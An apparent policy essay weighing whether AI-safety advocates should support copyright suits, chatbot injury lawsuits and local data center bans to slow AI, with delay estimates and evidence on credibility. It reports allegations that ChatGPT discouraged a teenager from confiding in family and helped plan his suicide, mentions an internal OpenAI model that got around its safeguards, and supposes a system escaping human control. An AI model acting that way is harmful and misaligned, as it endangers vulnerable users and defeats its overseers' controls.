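Dorrell's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* counts over 50 American copyright suits against technology companies. The companies' main defense is *fair use*, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it is *transformative* (adding new meaning or expression); the nature of the original work; how much of the work the defendant took; and the effect on the work's market.

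In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other on whether training AI on books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use because it was highly transformative. He compared it to the way a reader learns to write, and thought authors had no more reason to complain about competition from AI than about schools teaching children to write well. But he held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library.

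In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but he considered Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren badly mistaken, because a child who learns to write can't produce countless competing books in a fraction of the time a human author needs. Chhabria thought this *market dilution* would often make training unlawful. He decided for Meta only because the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and offered almost no evidence of dilution.

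Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz* in September 2025. The settlement covers about 480,000 books that the company had downloaded from two pirate libraries. It pays roughly $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees, and many authors split that with their publishers. It also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but it does not pay for training itself. Authors got nothing if Anthropic had bought and scanned their book, or if their publisher had failed to register the copyright in time. The authors gave up their claims over past copying of the listed books but kept those over future copying and the models' outputs.

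Authors therefore have a strong claim about piracy, but their claim about training is unsettled. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training is fair use, and other judges don't have to follow Alsup or Chhabria. Dorrell quotes the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, who doubts that market dilution will matter as much as Chhabria expects, because copyright "is not meant to insulate creators from competition". If he is right, authors who lose sales to machine-written novels may have no copyright claim for that loss.

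The digital rights group EFF agrees that creators have "a legitimate gripe" but thinks the companies have the better legal argument. It also doubts that expanding copyright would help, because broader rights would not protect jobs from automation and might leave AI to companies rich enough to buy licences. So someone can accept that creators have been harmed and still think copyright law is the wrong remedy.

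### Injuries blamed on chatbots

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that imitated a fictional character, and that the company had designed its product to encourage such attachments without adequately protecting children. The company argued that its chatbots' output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

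In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the federal judge Anne Conway declined to accept that answer so early in the case. She let most of the claims go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. The ruling was important for later plaintiffs, but she did not find that the chatbot had caused the boy's death, because judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle, but did not publish the terms.

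Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that over months of conversation ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide, and that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had violated the terms of use by bypassing its protections.

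The conversations are unusually good evidence of what the chatbot told him, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without it, because suicide usually has several causes. Courts have traditionally hesitated to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide.

A family can deserve help before it has proved its case, since a lawsuit is one of the main ways to find out what happened. A sponsor who pays for a credible claim can therefore rely on a weaker version of premise 1, that the harm is likely enough to deserve a hearing. A campaigner who tells voters that chatbots have killed children needs the stronger version, that chatbots caused the deaths, and neither Conway's ruling nor the *Garcia* settlement established that.

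### Matching the remedy to the harm

The argument supports only helping people get redress, and the redress has to address the harm they suffered. If data centers raise their neighbors' electricity bills, regulators can make the data centers pay. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators ordered large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects households from paying for power lines that a company asks for and then doesn't need.

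Towns can protect their water in a similar way. In December 2024 Marana, Arizona, barred its water department from supplying drinking water to cool data centers. The town later approved rezoning land for a data center, and the Congressional Research Service reports that a local irrigation district expects to supply it with water unfit for drinking. Han and colleagues recommend that companies report their peak water use and pay for enough new capacity to leave the town with as much as it had before.

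Remedies can also interfere with each other. A data center that stops cooling itself by evaporating water needs more electricity, especially on hot afternoons when the grid is already under strain. Companies report that water cooling can cut a data center's electricity use by 25 to 35 percent. A campaigner who gets a data center to use less water may therefore make the neighbors' electricity problem worse, so anyone seeking redress for them would have to consider both.

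A ban on new data centers is a poor remedy for any of these harms. It stops even a project that would use recycled water and pay for its own power, and it does nothing about turbines already running or bills that have already gone up. It also hurts people who have done nothing wrong, such as electricians who would have built the data center and residents whose schools would have received the taxes. A ban may still be justified, but its supporters need to show more than that the harms are real.

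Macdonald (2026), in *Do the environmental costs of AI data centers justify construction moratoria?*, an essay in an undergraduate ethics journal, argues that a ban is justified only if the harm meets at least one of three conditions. The harm must be *rivalrous* (data centers noticeably reduce what is left for others), impossible to fix with narrower policies, or lasting. He concludes that data centers meet none of these conditions, because they use a tiny share of the world's resources, governments could tax pollution or allocate water rights, and the technology is becoming more efficient.

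His comparison with world totals misses the most serious harms. Plentiful water elsewhere doesn't help Newton County if the county has none to spare. The harm there is rivalrous, which by his own rule should be enough to allow a ban. But he also imagines a town that has to pay more for water because it shares a lake with a data center, and he argues that the town should divide up the water rights before resorting to a ban. That is a better rule than the one he states, because even a severe harm doesn't justify a ban if a cheaper and narrower measure would fix it.

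The best argument for a temporary ban is that narrower measures take time. A county may need months to find out how much water a project would use on the hottest day, and its agreement with the developer may forbid officials to disclose the figure. Once the county approves the project, it loses much of its bargaining power. A pause of 90 days, or perhaps a year, while officials write rules on water and rates can therefore be part of redress. The argument weakens as the pause grows longer, and it doesn't apply to a county that already has good rules.

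The rules that Food & Water Watch wants before construction resumes would also cover AI itself, including its effects on jobs, privacy and democracy. Senator Sanders's bill would stop construction until Congress protects the public from the dangers of AI. People may have good reasons to support the bill, but the wells in Newton County are not among them, because protecting every well in the country would not meet its conditions. Its supporters have to defend it as a way of regulating AI.

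Residents can also argue that they don't need to prove harm, because a community may refuse a large building it simply doesn't want. Counties turn down casinos and quarries on similar grounds. This is a reasonable argument about local self-government, but an outsider who relies on it is trying to influence what a community wants rather than helping victims get redress. The community therefore has a stronger interest in knowing her motives.

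### When the victim wants to settle

A sponsor can back a real grievance and seek a fitting remedy, yet still end up working against the victim. The *Bartz* settlement is a useful test of this, although there is no evidence that anyone who wanted to slow AI sponsored the case.

An author with one book on the list can accept about $3,000 or go to trial. The law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each work if the infringement was deliberate, so she might win far more. But she might get the minimum, or wait years for an appeal and then lose. If she thinks a trial offers a 20 percent chance of $10,000 and otherwise nothing, it is worth $2,000 to her on average, so she should settle.

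Now suppose that her sponsor fears extinction from AI and cares about the case only because it might delay Anthropic. The settlement gives him very little. It did not require Anthropic to withdraw a model or stop training new ones, and it ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling that training was fair use. For the sponsor, even a small chance of a crippling verdict might be worth more than any payment to the authors. He would want her to refuse the $3,000, even though she would be giving up more the less likely she was to win.

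He could remove her financial risk by promising her $3,000 if she lost, provided that the rules on outside funders allowed it and she remained free to accept the settlement offer. But *Bartz* was a class action, in which a few authors sued on behalf of everyone whose book was on the list. If he persuaded those few to reject the deal, he would also be risking the money of hundreds of thousands of strangers. To protect them all, he would have to guarantee the whole $1.5 billion.

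The sponsor would do better to look for authors who already wanted to keep fighting, because he would not have to talk them out of a payment they wanted. Class members could opt out of the settlement and sue separately, and some did. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued Anthropic and five other AI companies, complaining that the settlement's $3,000 was only 2 percent of the legal maximum. Their interests could still conflict with the sponsor's if the companies offered more, because they objected to the amount, and a high enough offer would satisfy them without delaying anything.

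The same conflict can arise with other grievances. Garcia's settlement left other families without a verdict, but it spared her a trial about her son's death. Residents of Newton County might drop their opposition if a developer paid for a new reservoir. In each case the victims would have received redress, so a sponsor who pressed them to continue could no longer cite their harm as a justification.

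## Whether these fights reach dangerous AI

Suppose the residents of Newton County refuse to settle, and the county turns away its next data center. An advocate who backed them because she fears extinction has won that fight, but she has delayed dangerous AI only if the company would have used the data center to develop it and cannot build elsewhere. Critics of indirect slowing doubt that either condition holds.

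### Barnett's argument

In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a LessWrong post from December 2022, Matthew Barnett argued that these fights are poorly targeted. At the time, digital artists were protesting AI-generated pictures on the website ArtStation, and a few people were reportedly planning to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright law. Some of Barnett's friends thought safety advocates should side with these "neo-luddites" to slow AI down.

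Barnett replied that AI progress depends on several inputs, mainly computing power, data and algorithms, and that if a law blocks one, the others keep improving. The artists were not trying to prevent extinction, so the rules they wanted would not restrain the dangerous parts of AI development "except by coincidence". He wanted rules designed for *differential technological development*, which means holding back dangerous work more than work that makes AI safer.

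He also argued that restrictions affect what kind of AI people build. Developers who are short of data will build different systems from those who are short of computing power, and some systems are easier to *align* (get to pursue the aims their developers intend). If copyright law allowed companies to train only on public-domain works, a model might resemble someone from more than 95 years ago. Researchers might also lose access to data they need for alignment.

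Other people had already raised a different worry, called an *overhang*. Suppose a ban holds the largest training run at its present size for three years, while researchers and chipmakers keep preparing for bigger ones. If the largest run would otherwise have doubled every year, the first one after the ban could be eight times the size of the last one before it, and nobody would have had a chance to study the models in between. Barnett thought such a jump would very probably increase the total risk, but this was not his main objection. An overhang does harm when the restriction ends, whereas a badly aimed rule could do harm even if it were permanent.

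He worried that a bad rule would be hard to remove. Advocates who accept a poor law because it is better than nothing may be unable to replace it when they know more. This concern applies more to a copyright overhaul than to a one-year pause on building permits, which ends unless someone renews it.

Barnett made an exception for people who expected very powerful AI within five years. For them, he wrote, helping vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". He thought everyone else could expect better chances later, because people naturally care about human extinction and the danger would become more obvious. People do have more chances to argue for limits on those grounds now than in 2022, as Amodei's proposal for a federal law shows. But many people also expect powerful AI sooner than they did then, so more of them fall under the exception.

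### What his readers answered

Some commenters strengthened Barnett's argument. One pointed out that language models pick up human values mainly by imitating what people write. If the law let companies use the work of far fewer writers, models might learn a cruder version of those values. Another feared that copyright rules would slow responsible projects in the West while less responsible ones elsewhere carried on.

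Others thought he had the priorities backwards. One wrote that a strong restriction on data would clearly slow AI capabilities, while its effects on alignment were speculative and probably smaller. A second asked for a concrete scenario in which a copyright law hurt safety researchers more than it hurt everyone else, since only the difference matters. A third guessed that the most useful data for alignment would be of kinds that are rarely public anyway, such as scores and direct feedback. A reader who followed the artists' campaign said the artists wanted companies to ask permission or pay, not to stop using copyrighted work altogether.

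These replies considerably weaken the copyright example but do less to weaken the general point, because several of the critics agreed that advocates should judge each policy separately. Barnett did not ask anyone to shun the artists. He would not have funded their lobbyist, but he had no great objection to someone who said, "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason."

One commenter explained how a limit could help or hurt depending on where it was set, by comparing the resources needed to build transformative AI in different ways. As an invented example, suppose that brute force with today's methods would take 100 units of computing power and produce a system nobody could align. With better algorithms, a careless developer would need 10 units and a careful one 30.

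A cap of 50 units would then be ideal, because it would rule out brute force and leave room for the careful developer. A cap of 20 would be dangerous, because only the careless developer could work within it. A cap of 5 would stop everybody and gain time, but a government that later raised it gradually would pass through the range from 10 to 30, where only careless projects are possible. The commenter was unsure of both the real order of these thresholds and the overall conclusion. Still, the example shows why a safety advocate should care about the level of a limit, and nobody chooses that level when the limit is a by-product of lawsuits and zoning votes.

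### Training and public use

A reader of Ellen's plan for lawsuits objected that a model trained on geothermal or nuclear power is no less dangerous than one trained on coal. Ellen agreed, though he thought that making and running the hardware did other environmental damage.

The same reader thought liability law was poorly suited to AI that might suddenly become more dangerous, especially if this happened during development. Customers sue over products they have used, but the OpenAI model that got around its safeguards in September was internal. A law that compensates injured customers would have given the company little reason to be careful with it.

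Masley thinks data center bans also miss dangerous AI. He estimates that companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen campuses, most of them far from many angry neighbors (xAI's Colossus in Memphis is an exception). A ban that stopped one of these would matter more, but he knew of none that had. Most other data centers run finished models for customers. Blocking those makes AI slower and more expensive for the public but doesn't stop the training runs he fears. He considers this a bad trade, because people who rarely use the best models know less about what those models can do.

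But customers also pay for training, so a company that cannot serve them has less money for its next model. It can also move some chips between training and serving customers. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect slower construction to let developers concentrate on useful applications. If they are right, a shortage could draw effort away from the frontier. Masley's prediction requires companies to protect training by cutting service to customers, which they can do only as long as investors cover the lost revenue.

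Masley also worries that limits on large data centers could spread frontier training across many small sites, which would be harder to monitor for a government that later wanted to control training. Outsiders can find training fairly easily while it happens on a few enormous campuses that give off a great deal of heat. New York's pause, which applies to data centers of 50 megawatts or more, gives developers a reason to build smaller ones.

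### An estimate of five to ten hours

According to Masley, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year state ban on data centers probably delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley does not give the calculation, but simple assumptions lead to a similar answer.

If AI progress depended only on new computing power, losing a year of an average American state's additions would set AI back about 137 hours. This assumes that if the whole world added no computing power for a year, AI would fall a full year, or 8,760 hours, behind. An average state has a fiftieth of American construction. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, a column against the bans, puts the American share of newly acquired computing power at 78 percent in the first half of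 2026, so an average state accounts for about 1.6 percent of the world's new computing power. The 78 percent figure is close to the estimate by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

Next, suppose companies protect training, so that it is cut by only a tenth as much as it would be if they spread the shortage evenly. The delay falls to 14 hours. Finally, suppose computing power accounts for half of AI progress, and algorithms and data for the rest. The delay then falls to about 7 hours, in the middle of Narayanan's range.

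The tenth and the half are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The table changes one or more assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Delay |
|---|---|
| Average state, one-year ban | 7 hours |
| Same, but companies build four-fifths of the blocked capacity elsewhere | 1.4 hours |
| Texas, with a fifth of American construction | 3 days |
| Texas, with the shortage spread evenly between training and customers | 28 days |
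| Whole country | 14 days |
| Whole country, with the shortage spread evenly | 142 days |
| Whole country, spread evenly, but companies build four-fifths of the blocked capacity abroad | 28 days |

So "hours" is a fair summary of the delay for an average state but not for every ban. The law firm Foley & Lardner expects New York's pause to have a limited immediate effect on national growth because the state is not an active market for the largest data centers (*New York's AI Data Center Moratorium*). In Texas, by contrast, Republican governor Greg Abbott paused grid approvals for data centers of 75 megawatts or more in August and stopped environmental permits in September. Lacalle writes that this put almost 20 percent of planned American capacity at risk of delay. Developers abandon many planned data centers for other reasons, so the Texas rows probably overstate the delay.

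The delay would also come late because, as Brookings points out, moratoriums do not slow projects already under way. Lacalle estimates that building a 100-megawatt data center in the United States takes around 24 months, so a ban passed today would mostly affect the computing power available in 2028 or later. An advocate who expects the crucial training runs before then would gain almost nothing from the ban.

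The same method shows how much targeting matters. Suppose twelve new campuses of equal size will provide all of next year's added training capacity, and a ban delays one of them by a year. The world loses a twelfth of the added capacity. If computing power again accounts for half of progress, progress is delayed by about 15 days, more than 50 times the delay from banning everything in an average state.

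### Where blocked projects go

Narayanan's assumption that blocked data centers are never built elsewhere probably overstates the bans' effect. Masley has the impression that large AI companies seldom fight local opposition, because other counties usually want the project. Schrager similarly argues in *Expect more data center moratoriums* that if one state doesn't build data centers, another will.

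Individual cases are harder to interpret. Understanding AI reports that a developer withdrew a data center project in Matthews, North Carolina, and then turned to a similar one in Stokes County, about a hundred miles north. A reader disputed that this was a move, saying that the Matthews site covered 120 acres, while the Stokes County site covered 1,800 and was next to a coal plant. If the developer would have built in Stokes County anyway, the Matthews residents reduced total data center construction. If not, their victory may have led to a much larger data center. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives a clearer example, a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line.

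Developers can also move projects to another country. Singapore largely stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they were using so much electricity and land. Developers turned to Johor, just across the water in Malaysia, which soon became one of the largest markets in the region. Johor's cheap land and power would probably have attracted some of these projects anyway, but Singapore's pause did not stop the region from building.

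Moving abroad is not always easy, though. OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates in July 2025, but by the following April the industry had met setbacks both there and in Maine, according to *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). In *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, Korolov (2026) found moratoriums in numerous jurisdictions around the world and even more projects held up by shortages of power and other constraints. Building abroad can also be slower. Lacalle estimates that a 100-megawatt data center takes 42 months to build in Germany, a year and a half longer than in the United States.

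Nobody has published a good count of how many blocked projects reappear. Understanding AI cites an analysis by the news site Heatmap that found developers canceled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, with over $50 billion in planned spending. Developers canceled about 40 percent of the projects that met opposition. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports a larger count by Data Center Watch for the first three months of 2026, when opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion. Lacalle gives a total of about $198 billion for the first half of the year.

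These newer figures include delays, so they don't show that cancellations have tripled. Lacalle compares the $198 billion with $690 to $725 billion of AI investment in 2026. Companies spend a large project's budget over several years, and some of the delayed projects will still open, so the comparison doesn't show that opponents stopped more than a quarter of that investment.

How much cancellations reduce total construction also depends on what the developers do next. Suppose 100 projects of equal size meet opposition and developers cancel 40. The 40 percent rate is Heatmap's, and the other numbers are invented. If 30 of the cancelled projects reappear elsewhere six months later, opposition has delayed those 30 and permanently stopped 10. That is a real effect, but the permanent loss is only a quarter of the cancelled projects.

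### The coal-plant analogy

A commenter on Ellen's plan gave the best-known reply to the targeting charge. In the commenter's analogy, an environmental group is trying to stop a coal plant because of its carbon emissions, while local residents are suing and protesting because the developer lacks proper planning permission and the plant would spoil their view. Moving the plant to another town would satisfy the residents but not the climate campaigners. The commenter still thought the campaigners would be "insane" not to support the residents, who do most of the work. The fight costs the developer money and delays the plant, and new sites are hard to find, so the whole project might collapse. Some of the residents might also come to care about the climate, and a nice view is worth protecting anyway.

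Howell Township, Michigan, fits this description well. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting about a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta, in a town of about 8,000. More than a hundred spoke against it, and the meeting went on past two in the morning. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. The town passed a six-month moratorium in November, and the developer later withdrew. Someone who wanted less computing power to be built would have had little reason not to join the opposition.

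The analogy allows for projects that move, but it depends on new sites being hard to find, which is less true of data centers than of coal plants. A coal plant needs a supply of coal and power lines that reach its customers. A data center that trains models mainly needs land and electricity, because the company can send the finished model anywhere over the internet. Coal developers also faced competition from cheap gas, so a long delay could persuade investors to abandon coal, whereas an AI company that loses a site still wants the computing power.

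But land with a large supply of electricity is scarce, and Masley himself calls power the most important bottleneck. A developer who gives up a site with a grid connection may have to wait years for another. The analogy is therefore stronger when a site has something the developer can't easily get elsewhere than when several counties with equally good sites are competing for the project.

Blocking data centers would also differ from blocking coal plants even if no project could move elsewhere. Emissions add up, so each coal plant that nobody builds prevents a little warming. The danger from a frontier model does not add up this way. If one company trains a system that escapes human control, it will not help much that neighbors blocked 50 other data centers, unless blocking them delayed that system or made its developer more careful. Climate campaigners can therefore safely support almost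 any fight against a coal plant, while safety advocates have to ask which company wanted the data center and what for.

### Whether small costs add up

Some of Barnett's critics thought he expected too much of each restriction. One argued that anything that makes risky research harder or less profitable will slow it. Restrictions on image generators would reduce the revenue of companies that also do more dangerous work, and a ruling about pictures might later apply to other kinds of AI. On this view, many lawsuits and zoning votes could together slow dangerous research even if each had only a small effect.

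The hours in the earlier calculation add up to a delay of only 14 days if all 50 states banned data centers for a year and companies still protected training. The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement is also small for the industry as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or $1.5 billion about every 20 hours. The payment would have been a much greater burden for Anthropic alone than that comparison suggests.

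However, simply adding up the bans may underestimate the effect of the later ones. Developers refused by one state can go to the other 49, but once 30 have refused, they have to compete for power and land in the remaining 20. Texas therefore matters for more than its size, because it is one of the places where projects from other states would go. But its restrictions may change. Lacalle writes that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a formal moratorium, while a news report quoted in The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* includes her among politicians who want data centers to benefit their communities, "not stop them entirely".

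Small costs might also work by frightening investors, as Karpf hopes. Technology shares, including those of AI companies, fell by some $3 trillion in November, around the time of the midterm elections. But MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI stocks were already falling in October. The research firm Gartner had just estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Investors therefore had their own reasons to pull back, and campaigners can't take all the credit for the slowdown.

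A slower pace could help the industry. The National Memo supports a moratorium for now partly because spending is far ahead of plausible revenue, and a pause might narrow the gap and avoid a crash. If that argument is right, a pause could work against advocates who want AI development to stop for lack of money, because it would keep companies solvent that might otherwise have failed.

### A national moratorium with export controls

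Masley concedes that he could be badly wrong if the local campaigns grow into a national moratorium with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. He thinks such a moratorium might be good policy, though he isn't sure. Opponents of a pause also believe a national one would have a real effect on AI. Koopman and Frazier, criticising the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill in *The problem with pausing data centers*, write that "pausing data centers is pausing AI".

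A national ban would stop developers from moving to the next county or state, which is partly why AI Now favors one. But the table suggests that the delay would still depend heavily on how much of the blocked capacity moves overseas. If companies spread the shortage evenly, a one-year ban delays AI by 142 days when none of that capacity moves overseas and by 28 days when four-fifths of it does.

Export controls could make up much of that difference by keeping advanced chips out of foreign data centers. Lacalle opposes the moratorium, but one of his points suggests that combining it with export controls could work. He says China can build data centers and power plants quickly but lacks advanced chips, while the United States has the chips but lacks power and political support. A moratorium alone would let China narrow the gap as it obtained or made better chips, and export controls would slow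 this. They would not stop Chinese companies from improving their own chips, or anyone from improving algorithms.

Chip export controls would also have to cover friendly countries. The Carnegie Endowment describes Gulf states trying to attract AI developers as limits in the United States tighten. If a rule kept chips out of China but let American companies ship them to the Gulf, those companies could still train models there.

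In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), the pause advocate David Krueger argues that voters want a pause on AI itself and that stopping AI means targeting chips, which he thinks campaigners should do from the start. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" and describes democratic control over how AI develops as the real challenge. Both would have campaigners make demands about AI itself, although Krueger wants to stop AI and Jacobin wants to direct it.

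Local grievances give little support to that kind of demand. A chip that an American company ships to Abu Dhabi uses no water from Newton County and doesn't raise electricity bills in Ohio. Residents who only want to protect their wells have no reason to object to the shipment, so an advocate who wants their help stopping it would have to persuade them that the AI itself is dangerous.

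## What happens when a hidden motive or a false claim is exposed

To persuade the residents of Newton County that AI itself is dangerous, an advocate needs them to believe her. They may not if she earlier misled them about their wells, or about why she cared. The fear that indirect slowing will cost safety advocates their credibility depends on four steps:

1. An advocate hides her motive or makes a false claim.
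2. Someone finds out.
3. The people she was addressing trust her less.
4. Their distrust spreads to warnings about catastrophic AI.

The tactic backfires in this way only if an advocate hides her motive, someone exposes her, the audience stops trusting her, and the distrust spreads to the wider cause. Suppose she does hide her motive. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of exposure is 30 percent, the chance that exposure loses her the audience's trust is 80 percent, and the chance that the distrust then spreads is 25 percent, the chance of damage to the wider cause is 6 percent. Hiding her motive could still be a bad bet, because it only slightly improves her chance of stopping one data center, while the damage might make it harder to pass any limit on frontier AI.

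### How people might find out

Andy Masley knows of no AI safety group that spreads false statistics about data centers, and nobody has so far shown that one secretly runs a residents' campaign. But a group that tried either would have trouble keeping it secret. The 2022 forum threads about using copyright law to delay AI and Remmelt Ellen's plan to fund lawsuits are both public. They prove only that some people proposed the tactic, but a critic could quote them to make a later denial sound implausible.

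Lawyers can also demand private messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, a nonprofit that criticises the company, for all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. An advocate who has told a colleague in writing that she doesn't care about the wells might have to hand over that message.

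The risk of exposure also grows as more advocates hide their motives. If 20 advocates each do so in a separate campaign, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will be exposed. Opponents could then present that case as typical of the rest.

### Experiments on hidden sponsors

The closest test of the third step concerns *front groups*, organisations with public-spirited names that companies use to argue for their own interests. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) found that such campaigns worked, at least in the short term, while the sponsors stayed hidden. They turned people against the policy or issue the companies opposed and improved opinions of the front group. When the researchers revealed the sponsors, these gains disappeared and people thought worse of the companies.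 PR Watch's *Tracking the Front Group "Boomerang"* quotes the researchers' conclusion that exposure also damaged the front groups' credibility.

Concealment can be tempting because it often works until someone exposes it. Tobacco Tactics' *New TCRG research on public perceptions of industry science* describes a representative British survey indicating that front groups raise public trust in science paid for by tobacco companies. In a 2011 experiment on global warming, people who used the websites of fake grassroots groups became less certain about its causes than people who used the websites of real ones. The experiment is limited evidence about deception because the fake groups' sites were meant to cast doubt on humanity's role in warming, so their arguments may have made the difference. Comparing fake groups with real ones also doesn't show what happens when people learn that a group is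 fake.

People may distrust even an honest message because of who sponsors it. In another experiment, researchers showed 270 people advertisements that encouraged smokers to quit, varying the content and the named sponsor. People found the same advertisements less credible when they carried a tobacco company's name. This suggests that an advocate like Anna, who gives accurate figures about the wells and admits that she came because of AI, may lose some credibility by being open. She should lose less than a tobacco company would, though, because she plainly wants the result she is asking for. A tobacco company loses money if its advertisement succeeds, so people have reason to suspect a trick.

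Clara's situation differs from the ones in these experiments. The companies hid a financial interest, while she hides a fear that people will die, which her neighbors might find easier to forgive. She also has no sponsor. In the front-group experiment, people learned the truth from researchers with no stake in the dispute, but Clara's neighbors would probably hear about her motive from the developer and might not believe it. So the loss of trust could be smaller than in the laboratory. The results apply more directly to a safety group that secretly funds a residents' association, because that group would also be hiding a sponsor.

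*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* (2026) argues that people oppose data centers mostly because they distrust AI, technology companies and big money, and that opponents of new construction will "invent phantom concerns". If this is right, residents who already oppose a project may not care if they learn that a figure for its water use was wrong. The advocate who used the figure would be more likely to lose the trust of legislators, reporters and undecided people, whom she needs for any law on frontier AI.

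Some evidence suggests that candor helps. *Preregistration*, the plan for a large experiment on trust in climate scientists, reviews earlier studies in which people trusted scientists more when they admitted the limits of their knowledge or communicated uncertainty. Because those studies were about openness with evidence, they suggest that an advocate may gain trust by admitting that a hydrologist's forecast is uncertain, but they don't show what happens when she discloses another motive.

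### Whether distrust would reach warnings about AI

The fourth step has the least evidence behind it. Nobody seems to have tested whether exposing an advocate's hidden motive or false claim in a fight over water or copyright makes people doubt a warning about extinction. Researchers have studied trust in other parts of the AI debate. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, measured trust in AI companies with questions such as whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits.

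The closest recent study is about persuasion. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

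These people chose to attend, and there was no comparison group, so the figures don't show how the general public would react. The survey also didn't measure trust in the speakers. It does suggest that newcomers' views are the easiest to change. If so, an advocate who first meets people at a hearing about water is speaking to the listeners most open to her, and she could lose those listeners in particular if a hidden motive or false claim is exposed.

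Distrust might spread because residents can check claims about wells more easily than claims about AI. They can ask the utility for its records, but few of them can judge whether a future system would escape human control, so they have to decide whom to believe. If an advocate was wrong about the wells, they have a reason to ignore her warnings about AI. But safety advocates are no longer the only people giving those warnings. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed limits on their own industry, and a resident who stops believing Clara can still listen to them.

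Opponents have already tried to connect the movement against data centers with warnings about existential risk from AI. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) accuses foreign interests of backing the movement. It opens with a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April on "the existential threat of AI", and presents the panel as the culmination of the same foreign campaign. Two of the four speakers had ties to the Chinese government. The paper is evidence of what accusers will attempt, but it doesn't show that anyone believed them.

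### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction from AI and traced over $1 billion of their funding to a few donors in the effective altruism movement. By far the largest donor was Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organisation. Sacks also cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

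The donors did spend money on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy defended that work to Roytburg. But the $1 billion includes research into the danger and ways of reducing it, so it is not a publicity budget. The polls don't show that the money changed public opinion either, since China and the United States differ in many other ways that affect how people see AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes sympathetically about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better reason for doubt when he said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, more people would presumably worry about extinction.

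Sacks is a venture capitalist who wants little regulation of AI, so he had reason to discredit people asking for more. He was also attacking donors whose giving was already known. If one of them had secretly funded a campaign about water, he would have had much stronger evidence, because the grant would have linked the donors to a grievance that looked unrelated to their cause.

### Claims about China and foreign billionaires

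In May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed opposition to data centers partly on "foreign-sourced dark money", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Kevin O'Leary, the investor leading the Utah project, accused the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and a political consultancy of being Chinese "cells". He said his staff had studied internet addresses. The nonprofit's communications director said O'Leary had also alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was funneling millions of dollars.

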